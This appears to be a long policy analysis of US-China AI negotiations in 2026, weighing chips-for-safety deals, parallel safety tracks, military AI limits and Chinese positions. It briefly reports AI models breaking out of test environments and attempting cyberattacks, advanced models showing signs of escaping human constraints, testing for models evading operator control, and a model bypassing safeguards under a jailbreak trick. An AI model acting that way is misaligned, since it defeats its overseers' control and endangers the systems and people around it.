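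By autumn 2026, the pace of AI development had itself become a reason for a deal. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown in September, after unreleased models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) propose exchanging "throttling for pacing". The think tank IFP defines pacing as a policy that would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and, once research passed one, offer incentives to move resources to other work, such as running existing models and building applications.

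Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A joint slowdown would tend to do that, because it would preserve whatever lead the United States had when it began. They propose that Washington be ready to threaten throttling, which means deliberately holding back China's AI, so that Beijing prefers a mutual deal to the alternative. Mallaby would instead lift an existing penalty as a reward. If the threat works, Washington gives up less than it would under Mallaby's approach, but China can retaliate.

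Other proposals would use access to AI as an ongoing reward for good behavior. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) is modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered the benefits of nuclear technology along with controls on its dangers. In a later interview with Lawfare, O'Keefe named the plan's pillars as safety regulation, benefit sharing and non-proliferation. Members would regulate their own AI companies, keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and receive a share of the benefits in return. But O'Keefe wrote for the United States and its democratic allies, so his plan has no obvious place for China.

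*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that could in principle allow for a package deal. Under it, no state could import advanced chips unless an international AI agency had certified its regulation of the most advanced models. This participation linkage solves a problem with Mallaby's sweetener. Once Washington has lifted its controls and the chips have shipped, it has little left to withhold. Under certification, China would have to keep its safeguards in place to keep receiving chips.

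Even then, chips already in China would keep working for years after a breach. Rented computing power would be easier to withdraw. McGuire told Mallaby that if Chinese companies did all their training on American cloud services, Washington could shut them off at once. Mallaby doubted that Washington could tell which accounts were Chinese, since companies can hide behind fronts, but a deal could require them to register. Beijing, however, would be accepting restraints in return for access that Washington could end overnight. Mallaby acknowledges that European companies would rather not depend on services Washington can shut off, and China has much more reason to refuse.

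### Three packages and their terms

The proposals leave many details open. The table gives each package terms specific enough to test.

| Package | The United States would sign | China would sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chips-for-safety deal | Yearly licenses for chips better than the H200, which it could stop after a breach | Government tests of advanced models before release, and no open-weight release, at home or abroad, of models that fail them |
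| Military-civilian swap | A rule that a named commander must check the evidence behind an AI system's advice before approving a major operation | The same tests and limits on open-weight release |
| Military-civilian swap, reversed | Government tests of advanced models before release, and a duty on companies to report serious incidents | The same rule for its own commanders, in a published text |
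| Umbrella agreement | Limits on civilian models, military use, cyber operations and model theft, each with its own checks and penalties | The same limits, with the same checks and penalties |

Mallaby comes closest to proposing the chips-for-safety deal, although he would have both governments review models. His version would require more of Washington, which would have to supply chips and also regulate its own companies. He thinks the United States needs such a regulator anyway, and in May White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the White House was considering an order of this kind. If Washington acted for its own reasons, promising the same thing to Beijing would be a small further concession. By September, however, Trump was resisting new guardrails. Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 in January and got no Chinese safety commitment in return. The next chip to offer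 would probably be Nvidia's more advanced B30A, which Washington had not agreed to release when Domino Theory reviewed the debate in May.

The idea of trading limits on one side's military AI for safeguards on the other's civilian models comes from the theory of linkage, and none of the writers above proposes it. Its attraction is that it would not involve chips, which Greer kept out of the September talks. But in Shenzhen, Washington may have already given away the simplest military concession, human involvement in major operations. It cannot expect a concession in return for repeating that promise, so the swap in the table requires more. A duty to check the evidence might have stopped the boarding of the Chinese cargo ship earlier. In the reversed swap, China's published text would also show whether Beijing accepts the Shenzhen understanding.

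The closest proposal to an umbrella agreement is the "AI deal" in *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025). They thought Trump's transactional style could make an agreement easier, because he would not insist on shared values. Their deal would address both the militarization of AI and civilian disasters, such as a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen, and the two countries would check each other's compliance, probably by tracking computing power. As a concession other than chips, they suggest that Washington reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule. The United States would give up little by making this promise, and it might matter a great deal to Chinese leaders, who could otherwise cut corners on safety to catch up. But it would be hard to convince Beijing, because Washington could break the promise in secret.

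The industry analyst Paul Triolo proposes a similar list of subjects. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes his call for red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by third parties, but considers it too ambitious for the next phase of talks. It also quotes McGuire, a leading defender of the controls. Even he would accept "modest constraints" on American AI in return for limits on China's AI development, though he opposes offering chips in exchange. The separate penalties in the table are meant to contain false alarms. They would not satisfy the columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026), who rejects any package in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* because existential risks "can't become bargaining chips".

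### What the packages depend on

All three packages require the two governments to value the same items differently. Mallaby and McGuire disagree about whether this is true of chips. Washington gives up little by easing chip controls if they delay China by only a few months, but it may give up more than Chinese safeguards are worth if the gap in computing power will widen for years. The military-civilian swap requires one side to mind limits on its armed forces less than the other minds limits on its companies. An umbrella agreement has more room for such differences because it covers more subjects.

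A package deal also needs workable checks. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. The ban on open-weight release is the easiest term to check, because any violation would be public. It is harder to know whether pre-release tests were done honestly, and harder still to know whether a commander looked at the evidence before approving an attack.

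Finally, each government needs consent at home. In April 2026, while Mallaby was arguing for looser controls, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export control bills, and another bill before Congress aimed to stop the smuggling of American chips to China. China's leaders would have to restrain companies whose open-weight models are used around the world.

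## The case for separate tracks, and the case for signing no limits

Many American specialists want Washington and Beijing to cooperate on AI without trading for it. They favor separate tracks, in which talks on each issue go ahead whatever happens on the others. Another group, which puts the American lead first, accepts talks with Beijing but would sign no limits on American AI, or none until the lead is much longer. Both groups oppose a chips-for-safety deal. According to Semafor, the American debate over whether to talk at all does not follow party lines.

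### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". He studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He thinks each government should make its own AI safer because its own security requires it, regardless of what the other does. The two governments would then make the most important decisions at home.

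Through talks, each side could learn what safeguards the other has and how it tests for new dangers, such as a model's ability to design a pathogen or evade its operator's control. Leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume it has none, and may then neglect their own. Sheehan expects American officials to notice during talks whether their Chinese counterparts have thought hard about a risk, not to take their assurances at face value. The officials would learn much more about how well Beijing understands the risk than about whether it would keep a promise.

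Sheehan thinks Washington should walk away if Chinese officials only want to offer more work on AI safety in return for looser chip controls. He argues that the problem of AI safety keeps changing, so progress takes a sustained desire to solve it, and a government that worked on it as "a half-hearted concession" would fail. This is a good reason not to loosen controls in exchange for safety tests, because an outsider can't easily tell a thorough test from a careless one. It is a weaker reason to refuse a ban on open-weight release, because a company that keeps its model's parameters to itself has complied, even if reluctantly.

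Sheehan's colleague Scott Singer made a similar case on the eve of the Beijing summit in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He urged Washington to reject any chips-for-safety deal and called a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. He thought cooperation without such concessions had become possible because Chinese researchers now took extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab had run its own tests for such risks, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. If Chinese institutions already want to run these tests, Washington has less need to offer concessions in return. Singer would still keep some things secret, including the specialist biology that developers feed into their models.

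Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander adopt Sheehan's approach in their Brookings commentary. They want a regular exchange among technical experts on a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and faulty code that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would adopt a safeguard in exchange for one from the other. They see the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model. Each government had its own reasons to keep humans in control, so the two had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement.

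MacCarthy and Schonander would not use the talks to press China to restrict its open-weight models. Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies, and Washington encourages open models at home. Mallaby, however, would offer concessions to get restrictions on these models. Parallel action produces only the safeguards that each government already wants. Sheehan accepts that parallel action may not be enough, and treats binding agreements as a bonus.

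*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls the dialogue an "off-ramp" from the contest over AI. That seems too hopeful, because the talks would leave out chip controls and Chinese access to American models, two of the main things the governments are fighting over.

Sharing safety methods could also make China's AI more dangerous. Sheehan suggests that a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) raises the concern that "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage people to drive faster, which this test doesn't consider. American policymakers similarly once feared that giving Pakistan permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, would make it feel safe enough to keep its weapons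 at higher readiness.

Suppose a shared technique cuts the risk of an accident by 25% each time an army uses a model, but the army then uses the model twice as often. The expected number of accidents would rise by half, since 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. This danger is greater for a method that makes AI reliable in combat than for a test of whether a chatbot will help someone build a biological weapon.

### Military AI as a subject of its own

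In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler would start with military AI. They call it "the most tractable issue" because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. They expect other issues to be harder because distrust over COVID-19 and over Beijing's use of AI against dissidents complicates talks on misuse, and American and Chinese companies are competing for the same customers.

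Stokes and Remler want experts from both governments to work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, and then to extend the talks to conventional weapons. If an autonomous drone ship from one country collided with one from the other, for example, both governments would need to know whether it was an accident. Critics say that an agreement would bind the United States more than China. Stokes and Remler reply that Washington already has principles for military AI, and that 54 other countries support a framework that reflects them. A Chinese promise to follow similar principles would therefore require Washington to give up little.

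If Stokes and Remler are right, American military restraint would be a weak offer in a military-civilian swap, because Beijing would have no reason to concede anything for a limit that Washington already observes for its own purposes. The swap would work only if Washington offered a stricter limit, one that American commanders would rather not accept.

McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", the only military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, also covers conventional operations, which seems to support Stokes and Remler. But it includes only practices that armies already follow, so neither side had to give up an advantage.

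*How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports a poll in which Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial AI safety talks to rate 12 topics for US-China talks. The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. Biological and other weapons risks also ranked near the top when Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, so talks on misuse may be less difficult than Stokes and Remler suggest. The poll is weak evidence, since Kimmel found most of the participants through professional contacts.

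### How a lead could buy time for safety

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, agrees that safety talks should not cover chips, but he wants Washington to tighten chip controls during the talks, an approach he calls "maximum pressure". In his view, Beijing worries more about falling behind than about criminals with dangerous models, so it will not accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up. Closing loopholes in those controls could lengthen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing would then have more to gain from an agreement that put even modest limits on American AI, and more reason to fear that Washington would catch it cheating.

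Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy memo from May, links safety to a US lead, arguing that in a close race companies release models without careful testing and governments hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic wants Washington to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 and expects talks with China to go best from that position.

The memo also presents evidence that Chinese laboratories do less on safety. Only 3 of 13 leading laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, the DeepSeek model R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it would also profit from the policy it recommends.

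Suppose making a new model safe delays its release by six months. A company that is eight months ahead can do the safety work and still release first. A company that is three months ahead would end up three months behind, so it will be tempted to skip the work.

A lead helps only if the leading country uses it to improve safety, and there is little sign that Washington plans to. McGuire estimates that the United States already leads by eight months. The executive order on AI that Trump signed in June encourages but does not require companies to give the government up to 30 days with their most advanced models before release, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). In September, Trump said he was avoiding new guardrails to preserve the lead. A longer lead over China also would not ease the competition among American companies.

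Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites a mathematical model of AI races in which adding competitors makes the outcome more dangerous under some conditions and less dangerous under others. The model shows that less competition is not always safer, but it deals with the number of competitors, so it offers little evidence about how far ahead the leader should be.

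The lead McGuire wants would also take a long time to build. If Chinese companies needed two months to cover the ground that American companies cover in one, the lead would grow by half a month every month. Starting from 8 months in May 2026, it would reach 18 months in January 2028 and 24 months in January 2029. On Mallaby's estimates, a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos would arrive by July 2027, so McGuire's narrow safety talks would have to deal with that danger before the pressure had produced the lead he wants.

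### Why an uncheckable promise favors the cheater

In *AI Dialogue with China: Talk, But Don't Sign Anything*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomed the prospect of talks in May but warned against formal limits that neither side could check. Its main example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history while other members complied. R Street also points to Japan, which openly left the interwar naval treaties and began building warships without limits.

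R Street expects AI to be harder to check than either. Inspectors could measure a battleship's tonnage, but counting a model's parameters reveals little about what it can do. Research permitted under a treaty also looks the same from outside as prohibited research.

Suppose a limit on AI models is worth 2 to the United States if both countries keep it, −3 if China secretly breaks it, and 0 if there is no agreement. If Washington puts the chance of Chinese compliance at p, keeping the limit has an expected value of 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, which is positive only when p is above 60%. If inspectors would catch a breach early enough for Washington to drop the limit after losing 1, the expected value would be 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above about 33%.

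R Street's warning therefore applies most to limits that are burdensome to keep and hard to check, and not to safeguards that make a country safer whatever its rival does. Sheehan's approach relies on such safeguards. R Street approves of hotlines, voluntary norms and work toward consensus on military AI. Everything the two governments have agreed on AI so far fits that list, because no text they have published limits what either may build.

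McGuire is less absolute than R Street. He thinks no agreement could be verified today, but he wants to create the conditions for a later one. He expects that if the United States had a longer lead, its superior models would help it detect cheating, but he doesn't explain how. Better models might help American intelligence agencies break into Chinese networks or analyze what they find there, but they would be less useful for judging whether a Chinese laboratory had tested its models honestly.

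### Whether safety talks survive tighter controls

Paul Triolo, the industry analyst who proposed a broad list of red lines, thinks Anthropic's plan would damage the talks it hopes to have. In a reply to the memo quoted by Domino Theory, he wrote that Anthropic does not explain how deeper safety talks could survive "sharper competitive denial". He added that a strategy which publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Ding makes a related point about verification. If chips could one day report how their owners use them, Washington might lose that way of checking an agreement by tightening controls, since China would have fewer American chips.

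Events in the autumn of 2026 offer a partial test. In October, Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry condemned both moves but, in the same statement, asked Washington to "make good use" of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). After the new chip rule in November, the ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later, Trump and Xi greeted each other warmly in Shenzhen, and Ng reported a brief hug.

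Contact between the leaders therefore survived, but Triolo's claim was about technical talks, which may not have begun. He may yet be right, because leaders can meet on good terms while officials hold back the details that would make an exchange useful.

MacCarthy and Schonander read McGuire as wanting the new dialogue to aim for limits on both countries' AI, and they object that this would turn it into an arms control negotiation. But McGuire's article puts such limits much later. He wrote that Trump's goal in Beijing should be to create the conditions for an agreement, and he expected Beijing to value "modest constraints" on American AI only after China had fallen much further behind. For now, McGuire and the Brookings commentators want almost the same thing, a narrow dialogue on safety that leaves out chips. MacCarthy and Schonander look to gradual confidence-building to make limits possible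 later, while McGuire looks to leverage.

McGuire does not offer to relax chip controls as part of that later agreement, but he would still use them to change what Beijing will accept on safety. Anthropic expects even more from such pressure, and hopes for a future in which a commanding lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing on both AI governance and trade. People who put the lead first would keep chips off the agenda of the safety talks while relying on chip controls to influence the result.

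### How separate the tracks are

According to Asia Society, the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had assigned to Bessent. The Treasury does not usually play a large part in AI policy, and Bessent has a small staff. But no other American agency has both the expertise and the authority to lead. CAISI, the government's main center for testing advanced models, cannot stop a company from releasing one, and the agencies with more power know less about testing. Asia Society describes a similar gap between expertise and authority in China. R Street objects to the Treasury's role because it fears financial officials will want binding commitments to announce at a summit.

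The two governments also present their results together. At the end of the Washington summit in September, they announced the incident channel, faster work on military crisis communications and continued cooperation through the Board of Trade, which handles tariff cuts on non-strategic goods, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In his CNBC interview after Shenzhen, Bessent spoke for the administration on military AI and chip licenses, and mentioned a "robust discussion" of trade without giving specifics. AsiaOne reported that he also played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions.

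These are still separate tracks for the purposes of linkage, because neither government requires progress on one before it will move on another. Kimmel wants disputes over export controls to stay in economic channels, but on the American side the head of the economic channel also leads on AI. In practice, the AI talks also depend on the trade talks, because the officials who set up the AI dialogue could lose contact if the trade negotiations broke down.

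Washington has also insisted on the separation more than Beijing has. Greer kept chip controls out of the September talks, although Beijing wanted to reopen the issue. In November, according to Global Times, the Chinese commerce ministry protested that the chip rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders. The ministry did not mention the AI dialogue, but Beijing could use the same reasoning to argue that Washington had broken the understanding on which the dialogue rests.

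The tracks stayed separate from September to November, when both governments wanted their summits to succeed, but the tracks have not yet been through a serious crisis. Kimmel recalls that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. The climate talks were not about Taiwan, so keeping an issue off the agenda doesn't prevent a government from suspending talks over it.

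## How Chinese officials and scholars treat linkage

When China suspended climate talks in 2022, it acted on a principle its foreign minister had stated a year earlier. Beijing thought climate should be linked to its disputes with Washington over trade, human rights and the origins of COVID-19, while the Biden administration wanted to keep climate separate, according to *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*, a September 2021 news report. John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, had made that separation a condition of working together. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian had dismissed the idea early on, according to Asia Society.

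### The oasis and the desert

On September 1, 2021, Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, spoke by video to Kerry, who was in Tianjin for climate negotiations. Wang said the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later turn to desert too. He added that climate cooperation "cannot be divorced from the overall situation of China-U.S. relations". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), also records that he wanted Washington to stop treating China as a threat and a rival, and to respond to two lists and three "bottom lines" that Beijing had put forward. Wang did not offer deeper emission cuts in return.

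The next day Yang Jiechi, then the Communist Party's top diplomat, told Kerry that China was open to cooperation on climate, COVID-19 and economic recovery, provided it was "two-way and mutually beneficial" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Yang Jiechi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry*, 2021).

Beijing's withdrawal of cooperation over American conduct resembles enforcement linkage, except that the conduct need not break any agreement. It is not negotiation linkage, because Beijing does not specify what it wants in return for cooperating. Beijing can suspend talks whenever it judges the relationship bad enough, without saying in advance what would restore them. A single American concession therefore could not secure lasting cooperation.

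Wang repeated the point more gently in July 2023, telling Kerry that climate cooperation advanced "under the overall climate of China and the United States" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). Beijing does not always apply the principle. It suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, but four months later Xi joined Biden in affirming human control of nuclear weapons.

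### What Chinese officials have said about AI

The main Chinese statements on the AI dialogue since 2024 do not repeat the oasis image, though some express the same idea. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, was the Chinese co-chair at the Geneva talks in May 2024. Beijing had given the subject to the diplomats who manage the relationship, with the technology ministries in supporting roles. The Chinese side used the meeting to express "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI, as translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs. The Americans also complained about misuse of AI by China, according to PBS. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded that the two governments could not fully separate AI talks from the rest of their relations.

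Chinese officials softened their tone in 2026. Before the Beijing summit, Ambassador Xie Feng urged the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". On May 19 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced the new dialogue without attaching a condition, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) shows. At the White House in September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should each play to their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to 新华社's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). That was probably a complaint about export controls, but Xi did not ask for any particular control to be lifted.

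Four days later Guo called the AI dialogue an inherent part of building a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", as 吴 and 冯 (2026) reported in *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*. This applies Wang's doctrine more positively, since a bad relationship was a reason to doubt climate cooperation in 2021 and a better one is a reason to talk about AI in 2026. If relations turned bad again, the same reasoning would let Beijing stop the dialogue.

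By September the two governments had also agreed to base the relationship on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Renmin University scholar Diao Daming told the state radio broadcaster 总台环球资讯广播 (*中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心*, 2026) that reciprocity means a balance of rights and duties, so that one country does not enjoy all the rights while the other carries all the duties. By that definition, a swap of different restraints could count as reciprocal if the burdens were about equal. But the report also applies the Chinese word for reciprocity to the $30 billion tariff arrangement, whose two halves are equal. An umbrella agreement with identical limits would fit this usage more easily than a military-civilian swap.

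Beijing declined to link AI disputes to the November summit when reporters gave it the chance. On November 16, a journalist asked whether an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the meeting. The spokeswoman Mao Ning criticized "closed" and exclusive circles, then said only that the two sides were in touch about the summit (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). The next day, Guo accused Washington of repeatedly stretching the concept of national security to justify its new chip rule (ChinaTechNews, *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). A China Daily editorial on November 12 had called it contradictory to promote AI cooperation while restricting high-technology exports, but still supported US-China dialogue on AI (中国日报, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*, 2026).

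Xi was firmer about Taiwan. In September he said that careful American handling of the issue would lay a foundation for strategic cooperation. In Shenzhen he told Trump that Washington must "do the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in the relationship, according to Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026). He did not mention AI in that sentence, but a setback to the whole relationship would also affect the AI talks. Taiwan was the reason for the suspensions of 2022 and 2024. On the record so far, a crisis there is more likely than another chip rule to cause a halt.

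### The Tsinghua essays of June 2026

Chinese scholars can propose terms more freely than a spokesman, but they cannot commit the government. Some of the most detailed proposals are in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The center has held 14 rounds of unofficial AI talks with Brookings and does research for several Chinese ministries, including foreign affairs and finance. Contributors to the collection probably stay within what officials will tolerate, but their proposals don't necessarily reflect what officials intend.

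Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, proposes expert talks on the most advanced models, a channel for reporting major incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and confidence-building on military AI and cyber operations. She worries most about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and about a malfunction that one government mistakes for an attack by the other. In a separate article in May she called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and asked for narrow subjects instead, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China. She counts export controls among the policies that have turned AI governance into strategic competition, but she asks Washington for "a shift in mindset" and does not make chip relief a precondition. She thinks cooperation would make each country safer,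 so her case does not depend on concessions in other areas. Sheehan argues much the same from the American side.

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the center, would widen the agenda further. He wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, and Beijing and Washington to consider extending it to other strategic weapons. Experts would divide nuclear systems into steps, from deployment to decision, and agree on red lines for AI at each. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. On the civilian side, he proposes shared ways of classifying risks, talks on unemployment caused by automation, and joint work on disaster forecasting and disease warning. For now, he would exclude substantive military talks and military technical cooperation, because neither country will soon be open about its nuclear forces. He does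 not mention chip controls, so he does not make them a precondition.

Sun ranks the issues by difficulty in the reverse order of Stokes and Remler, who called military AI the most tractable. If Beijing agrees with him, Washington would find it easier to obtain Chinese civilian restraint than Chinese military restraint, which favors the version of the swap in which the United States supplies the military restraint. But his civilian list consists of assessments and joint projects, with no duty to test a model or hold back a release.

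Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, compares how the two countries approach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and reason across many fields. He says the United States follows a "model-centric path" that concentrates money and computing power on a few companies' best models, while China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path" that spreads computing networks, data and applications through the economy. China's strategy documents do not use the term "artificial general intelligence". Lu ranks neither path above the other. He neither proposes nor rules out a bargain, and he mentions export controls only as one way Washington protects its lead.

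His comparison still matters for linkage because, if he is right, a limit on the strongest models would hurt the United States more than China. But the difference is easy to exaggerate. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Stanford's AI Index, put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular ranking in March 2026 (Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). Chinese companies are evidently competing to build the strongest models too.

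Qi Haotian of Peking University wants military AI to become a core subject of security talks, on a par with nuclear weapons. He would start with codes of conduct and crisis communication and perhaps later add a limited exchange of methods for testing military systems. His plan for an incident channel is more specific than anything the two governments have published. A message would give the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident the sender was about who caused it, any signs of faking, and the steps taken to contain it. Officials would use the channel to find out whether an anomaly was real and spreading, and leave the question of blame for later.

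Qi does not ask either country to give up military advantage unilaterally, and he expects that neither will "make concessions on its own initiative". He does not discuss chip controls, but he argues that a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first would help keep AI from upsetting deterrence. AI may help the stronger side find the weaker side's nuclear forces, which could tempt the weaker side to fire before it lost them. China has long made such a promise and the United States has not, so Washington would have to make nearly all the changes. Qi presents the promise as a useful addition, not as a condition for talks. Neither he nor any other contributor speaks for the Chinese armed forces, which would have to agree to a military restraint.

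Dong Ting, also at the center, makes a proposal on disinformation that is close to a purely separate track. The two governments would consult for a few hours before reacting politically to a suspicious video, and would make their labels for AI-generated images readable in both countries. Dong stresses that neither side would have to set aside its existing disagreements to take these steps.

### Three principles, and chips as a test of sincerity

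Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance center at Fudan University, set out three principles for a dialogue in May: reciprocity, bounded scope and openness. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarized them.

Cai uses "reciprocity" to mean that both sides share incident reports, model evaluation methods and deepfake detection techniques. China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessment systems that Washington alone had defined. This would rule out the simplest chips-for-safety deal, in which China tests its models to an American standard and the United States contributes only hardware.

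Bounded scope limits the talks to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems, and AI in nuclear command. Cai warns against using safety as an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange as security threats. Mallaby's main request, an end to open-weight release of powerful models, falls outside that scope unless Beijing came to see a particular model as a cyber weapon.

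Openness means global AI governance must include developing countries and cannot become a club of a few technological powers. Guo states the same position for the government, which wants the United Nations to be the main channel. But an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, argues that only China and the United States can move the world toward an effective framework. Sun is closer to Cai and says bilateral cooperation should not create a "G2".

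Three research assistants at Cai's center, Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi, come closer than any of the Tsinghua authors to making chips a condition. They call the chip issue the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. But they expect technical consultations on one issue at a time while the dialogue continues, rather than a single sweeping relaxation.

The Fudan researchers also doubt that Beijing would take chips on American terms. Under the rules of January 2026, the US government received a share of the revenue from H200 sales and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. They think China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access, or to build critical computing systems on supplies it considers unstable. A chips-for-safety deal with yearly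 licenses would face the same objection.

### The Qiushi essay on losing control

How much Washington would have to offer for Chinese safeguards depends partly on how seriously China's leaders take the dangers of AI. One piece of evidence is *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay by 青原 (Qing Yuan) published on November 16, 2026, in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal. The essay says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. It also warns that errors by military algorithms could quickly escalate a conflict.

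Party theorists thus treat loss of control as serious enough to put before officials across the country. On November 27, *Qiushi*'s website reran the first part of the essay, which includes the survival warning (求是网, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, 2026). But the essay is not binding, and the warning is one sentence in a paragraph that also covers deepfakes and attacks on water systems. Qing Yuan calls for safety red lines but does not say where they should be. The essay proposes no limit on training or releasing a model, and it rejects any single regulatory template for all countries.

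The essay's explanation for stalled cooperation comes close to the oasis doctrine. Qing Yuan argues that repeated unilateral export controls and exclusive groups have worn down trust between the major powers, which has held back work on controlling military AI, sharing open-source technology and assessing risks jointly. The essay appeared a month after Beijing drafted its own export controls on AI technology. It does not promise that cooperation would follow if Washington lifted its controls. It blames the same cause for problems in both civilian and military AI, and does not suggest trading restraints in one for restraints in the other.

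The essay proposes starting with what it calls low-sensitivity subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and building trust before moving to harder ones. But Washington would have little reason to ease a chip control in return for a shared flood forecast. Xiao would start with much more sensitive subjects, cyberattacks and biological risks, because she thinks they are too urgent to put off until trust is built. The Chinese government has already gone further than *Qiushi* recommends, because the incident channel it accepted in September deals with threats to national security.

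## What each government wants and what it could give up

A trade is possible only if each government wants a concession from the other more than the other minds making it. Officials have reason to exaggerate how much a concession would hurt them, so what the two governments have licensed, blocked and refused to sign is better evidence of their priorities than their speeches. Five items could go into a deal: advanced chips, open-weight models, access to American models, AI in conventional military operations, and AI in nuclear command.

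### H200 licenses, and what Beijing asks for instead

Beijing has complained about American chip controls more persistently than about any other AI issue, yet it has kept out most of the chips that Washington would let it buy. The United States allows each approved Chinese company to buy up to 100,000 H200s, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

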